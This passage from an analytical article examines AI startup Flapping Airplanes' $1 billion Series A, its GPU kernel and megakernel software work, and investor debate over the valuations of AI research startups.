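The details fit less well with GV's account of what the race is about. Pachocki proposed tracking how well a model predicts, however the lab achieved it. If the labs believed that intelligence was simply a matter of power, compute and data, the obvious thing to limit would be compute, which is also easier for outsiders to count. A METR employee, speaking personally, called Pachocki's proposal much better than limiting compute alone, because a large part of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

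Anthropic had the opposite worry. According to Lorica's summary of its reply, a limit on pretraining would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. Labs could also use the time to look for better ways to train. Jared Kaplan, who wrote the reply in December, was also lead author of the 2020 scaling laws paper. He now argues that pretraining loss, which those laws predict, misses much of what makes a model capable.

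## The $1 billion round and the work on chip software, October 2026

On 21 October 2026, nine months after its seed round, Flapping Airplanes announced that it had raised $1 billion. It still had no product and had not shown that it could train a model on less data. Investors had seen its software for getting more work out of Nvidia's chips. That software could be most valuable to the large labs that GV had criticized.

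### The Series A

Index Ventures and Lux Capital led this Series A, the company's second main funding round. Sequoia, GV and Kleiner Perkins also took part, according to Stanciuc, who cites Bloomberg's report of a $6 billion valuation. Nvidia is also an investor.

In July, the press reported that the company was in talks at a valuation of $5 billion. This may be the same price, because if the $6 billion includes the $1 billion of new cash, investors valued the existing company at $5 billion. In that case, the seed investors' shares would be worth about 3.3 times what they paid ($5 billion ÷ $1.5 billion), a little less than if the existing company were worth the full $6 billion. The multiple would be lower still if the company had issued other shares in the meantime. The gain is only on paper, and Index, which helped set the new price, already owned shares.

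Flapping Airplanes has about two dozen employees, according to *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff* (Rojas, 2026). Its valuation is therefore roughly $250 million per employee, up from $136 million in January.

The company said it had spent the year working on new basic operations for Nvidia's graphics processing units, or GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models. Aidan Smith told Bloomberg that the company had been writing its own version of the software that runs the chips.

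### Why chips sit idle

A kernel is a program that runs on a GPU. *What happens when you run a CUDA kernel* (Finn, 2026) follows a simple one that adds two lists of about a million numbers. The computer's main processor copies the lists into the GPU's memory and launches the kernel. The GPU then runs 4,096 groups of 256 threads, each thread adding one pair of numbers, and the main processor copies the answers back. This takes tens of millions of instructions on the main processor, though much of that is setup that a longer program would do only once.

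Putting text through a language model once, which engineers call a forward pass, can take about a hundred kernels in a row even for a small model, and the GPU loses time each time it moves from one to the next. Starting a kernel takes a microsecond or two, during which the chip does nothing useful. A kernel also normally can't start until every piece of the previous one has finished, so some processors sit idle while others finish the last pieces. Nvidia's B200 chip, for example, has 148 processors. If a kernel splits its work into 512 equal pieces, the chip gets through three full rounds of 148 and has 68 pieces left, which leaves 80 processors idle in the last round. When the next kernel starts, it has to fetch some of the model's parameters from memory before it can do any arithmetic with them.

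These gaps hardly matter for a kernel that runs for a second. But a kernel that takes two microseconds to start and ten to run wastes a sixth of its time.

### Ben Spector's work at Stanford

Ben Spector worked on this problem as a doctoral student. In October 2024 he, Chris Ré and three colleagues published a paper on ThunderKittens, a set of tools for writing fast kernels. Its basic unit is a tile of 16 by 16 numbers, because the fastest circuits on a modern GPU multiply small blocks of numbers. Programmers write operations on tiles, and the tools help keep those circuits supplied with data.

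ThunderKittens matched the best existing software at multiplying matrices and at running ordinary attention, the operation at the centre of the transformer. It was 10–40% faster at the part of training that works backwards through attention. It ran two less common designs, state space models and linear attention, 8 and 14 times faster than the best alternatives.

In May 2025 Spector and his Stanford colleagues went further and put a small model's entire forward pass into one kernel, a "megakernel", which the GPU launches once. Each processor on the chip runs a small interpreter, which works through a list of instructions the programmers prepared in advance. When a processor finishes an instruction, it raises a counter in memory. Another processor that needs the result checks that counter and continues once it is high enough, without waiting for the rest of the chip. Each processor can also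 start fetching the parameters for its next instruction while it finishes the current one.

The group tested this on a Llama model with about 1.2 billion parameters, generating one piece of text at a time. For each new token, the chip has to read nearly all the parameters, about 2.5 billion bytes. Nvidia's H100 can read about 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so even perfect software would need about 0.75 milliseconds per token. Popular systems such as SGLang and vLLM reached at most half that speed. The megakernel reached 78% and took just under a millisecond, making it more than 1.5 times as fast as SGLang and almost 2.5 times as fast as vLLM.

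This test favoured megakernels, because a GPU running a small model for one user runs many short kernels and spends a lot of time waiting. In September 2025 the group built a megakernel for a 70-billion-parameter model spread over several chips. It processed tens of thousands of requests about 22% faster than SGLang. This result is a more realistic guide to what megakernels can do in a busy data centre, and a speedup of that size would still save a lot of money for a company that spends billions of dollars on chips.

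### The Kittens Virtual Machine

Flapping Airplanes calls its own framework the Kittens Virtual Machine. A virtual machine is a program that runs instructions written for an imaginary computer. The Stanford interpreter works in much the same way, so the company probably built on that design. According to EconoTimes, the founders say the software coordinates work across GPUs and can handle training, running models and other computing in one program.

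That is more ambitious than the Stanford megakernels, which only ran trained models. Training also needs a backward pass, in which the computer works out how to change each parameter to reduce the loss. It has to keep many intermediate results from the forward pass for this, and the chips have to exchange their results before updating the model.

Barber (2026), in *Make this forward pass as fast as possible*, writes that the company raised the $1 billion partly by showing the framework doing efficient forward and backward passes while, "for some reason", playing the video game Doom. The company may have chosen Doom because the game has nothing to do with neural networks, so running both would show that the framework is good for more than one kind of program.

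The demonstration is evidence that the company has very good engineers, but it doesn't show whether a model can learn from less text. Barber, who works at Meta, gives no speeds for it, and no independent benchmark of the framework seems to have appeared by early December. No data-efficiency results seem to have appeared by then either, although the founders said in January that they would soon release some of their research. Nine months is a short time for fundamental research, so the lack of results is only weak evidence that the programme is failing.

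It may also be hard to stay ahead in chip software, because AI is getting good at writing it. *Surprisingly Fast AI-Generated Kernels We Didn't Mean to Publish (Yet)* (Ouyang, Mirhoseini and Liang, May 2025) describes kernels that a language model wrote while the researchers were trying to generate training data. One matched the standard version of matrix multiplication, and another ran layer normalisation, a common operation, almost five times as fast as the standard version. The tests used fixed problem sizes and a more precise number format than labs usually use for large models, so human experts had probably put less effort into the standard versions used for comparison.

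By November 2026, Barber was asking whether engineers still needed the traditional software that turns a model into fast chip code, or could leave the job to AI agents. The cloud company Together had found that giving its agents strategies written by experts worked less well than telling them to make the forward pass as fast as possible. A company called Hyperstition was generating fast kernels for many kinds of models. Somebody also put an open-source imitation of Flapping Airplanes' demonstration online almost immediately. Barber doesn't report how well the imitation works, and it may be much worse than the original. But the large labs have better coding agents than anyone else, and a strong reason to use them on this problem.

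### From data to "chip and data supply"

In January, Sequoia's David Cahn had written that data, not compute, was holding AI back. In October, Asher Spector told Bloomberg that the company's basic thesis was that demand for AI would outpace "chip and data supply". The thesis now included a shortage of chips as well as data, and nearly all the work the company had to show concerned chips.

Index Ventures changed its description of the company in a similar way. In January, Mark Xu and Shardul Shah stressed how much less data people need than models do. Index lists their October post as "Toward More Efficient AI: Leading Flapping Airplanes' $1B Series A", and EconoTimes reports that Index has described the company's work as an effort to improve efficiency in AI computing. Efficiency can refer both to a model learning from less text and to a chip spending less time waiting, but a company could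 achieve either without the other.

The new thesis is easier to believe than the old one, since few people in the industry doubt that chips are scarce, and in December 2025 Cahn himself had predicted shortages. It is also much less distinctive. Fortune (2026) reports that Sail Research, which is building a system for running AI agents that work for hours at a time, raised $80 million at a $450 million valuation in June. Kleiner Perkins led Sail's latest round and Sequoia took part, so two of Flapping Airplanes' October investors had already backed another company that helps people run AI. Flapping Airplanes' valuation was 13 times higher. Unless investors thought its chip software was far better, they can't have been paying that much for the software alone. Presumably they were still paying for the team and for the chance that it solves data efficiency.

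### Who gains from faster chips

Spector said that getting 10% more performance from each chip would be "tremendously economically valuable". He is right, but most of that value would go to whoever owns the most chips. Nvidia sold $193.7 billion of data-centre equipment in its last fiscal year. If software made all of it 10% more productive, the buyers would gain about $19 billion worth of extra equipment. A startup that spent its whole $1 billion on computing would gain $100 million worth.

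The company's most advanced work would therefore help the large labs to scale. This fits badly with the essay in which GV dismissed "optimizing the status quo" and appealed to recruits who were tired of making small improvements to other companies' models. Improving chip performance by 10% is the kind of work GV was inviting them to leave.

The company's plan for making money is also awkward for GV's argument. Spector said Flapping Airplanes would eventually sell technology that makes AI cheaper for other companies to use, whereas GV had complained that scale orthodoxy was turning startups into "licensing vehicles". If GV meant startups that resell a large lab's model, the comparison is unfair, since Flapping Airplanes would be selling its own invention. If GV meant startups that end in licence-and-hire deals, the comparison is closer. A small team with valuable software for Nvidia's chips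 and Nvidia as a shareholder is an obvious candidate for such a deal. Nvidia had agreed in August to pay $6 billion to license software from Poolside, the same amount at which investors now value Flapping Airplanes. There is no sign that the founders want a deal like this, and having raised $1 billion, they don't need one soon.

### Why a new algorithm might need new chip software

The best defence of the year's work is that researchers can't fairly test a new training method with software written for the old one. In 2020 the computer scientist Sara Hooker called this the "hardware lottery". She argued that an idea can beat a better one because it suits the chips and software of its day.

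The ThunderKittens results are good evidence for this. Spector's tools made little difference to the speed of ordinary attention, which Nvidia and others had spent years improving, but they made linear attention 14 times faster. Anyone who had tried linear attention with the older software would have seen it run much slower than it could. A company looking for something stranger than linear attention could expect even less help from existing kernels.

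Faster software would also suit the kind of learning the company is interested in. Kim and colleagues found that smaller batches, with fewer examples per parameter update, helped a model learn mathematics from less text. Small batches give a GPU less work in each kernel, so the gaps between kernels take up a larger share of the running time. And if data-efficient models turn out to be larger than today's, as Smith suspects, the company will need to get as much as it can from every chip.

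This is a plausible research plan, though in the reported remarks Ben Spector justified the chip work by its economic value. A less flattering explanation is that Spector already knew how to build fast kernels, and the company had to show something before it could raise $1 billion. Both explanations could be true. The research explanation will be more convincing if the company uses its framework to train a model in a way that existing software made impractical.

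### The neolabs and the "Anti-Consensus Bet"

Investors backed several similar companies in 2026. Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March, when it was less than three months old, at a pre-money valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Nvidia invested in that company too. David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence raised more than $1 billion in April, and Mirendil, another research startup, raised $200 million in June. Jerry Tworek's Core Automation had been seeking up to $1 billion. Stanciuc adds that Flourish, which is developing brain-inspired AI that uses less energy, was reportedly raising about $500 million in May.

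GV had called its investment "The Anti-Consensus Bet", but by October that was hard to defend as a description of investors' views. The founders had raised nearly $1.2 billion in nine months from some of the best-known investment firms, and they had rivals with much the same pitch. Index's website calls the founders "cheerful contrarians", but it also lists a post called "Celebrating Anthropic's IPO", which suggests that Index had also invested in one of the labs the founders are supposed to disagree with.

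The bet was still small in dollar terms, though. AMI Labs, Ineffable Intelligence, Mirendil and Flapping Airplanes together raised about $3.4 billion in 2026, while Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round. Most investors in AI evidently still expected the large labs to win, and many were willing to put a little money into alternatives in case they didn't.

### Are the valuations reasonable?

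Some investors think these early rounds are far too big. On the podcast This Week in Startups, Mike Maples said that among companies that sold or went public for very large sums, the biggest seed round he could find was the security company Wiz's, at $21 million. Flapping Airplanes' seed round was more than eight times that. On the same podcast, Ben Lerer thought prices were rising only because none of the companies that had raised $100 million Series A rounds had collapsed yet. Neither was talking about Flapping Airplanes specifically, but its Series A was ten times as large as the ones Lerer had in mind.

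Maples' comparison is a bit unfair, because seed rounds of more than $100 million were almost unknown until recently and the companies that raised them have had little time to reach an exit. Training models also costs more than writing security software. But his observation shows that very successful companies have usually started with much less money, and that investors have little history for judging how seed rounds this large turn out. Lerer's warning is harder to dismiss, because a startup with no customers can't miss a sales target, and its valuation can keep rising for a long time before anyone finds out that the research has failed.

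The investors answer that current sales are the wrong thing to measure. Rojas writes that venture firms no longer value such companies on what they sell today, and Cahn had argued in January that progress towards general intelligence would probably be extremely valuable. Maples accepts a version of this, since he thinks founders are entitled to burn investors' money if that brings enough growth and market dominance to justify it.

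That argument has some force, because the possible payoff had grown almost as much as the price. A seed investor hoping for another Anthropic needed just under a 1% chance of success to break even. By October Flapping Airplanes' valuation had quadrupled, but Anthropic's had risen from about $350 billion to $965 billion in its last private round. On the same assumptions, an investor who bought at $6 billion would get back about 80 times the money if the company succeeded, and so would need a chance of about 1.2%. Investors could therefore pay four times as much without being much more confident in the founders. But they had to assume that a latecomer could be worth as much as Anthropic, which owes its value to the approach that GV thought was running out.

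They also had more protection than the seed investors. Venture investors normally have the right to get their money back before founders and staff receive anything from a sale. A buyer who wanted only the chip software and the people who wrote it could repay every investor in full by paying about $1.2 billion, even if the company had made no progress on data efficiency.
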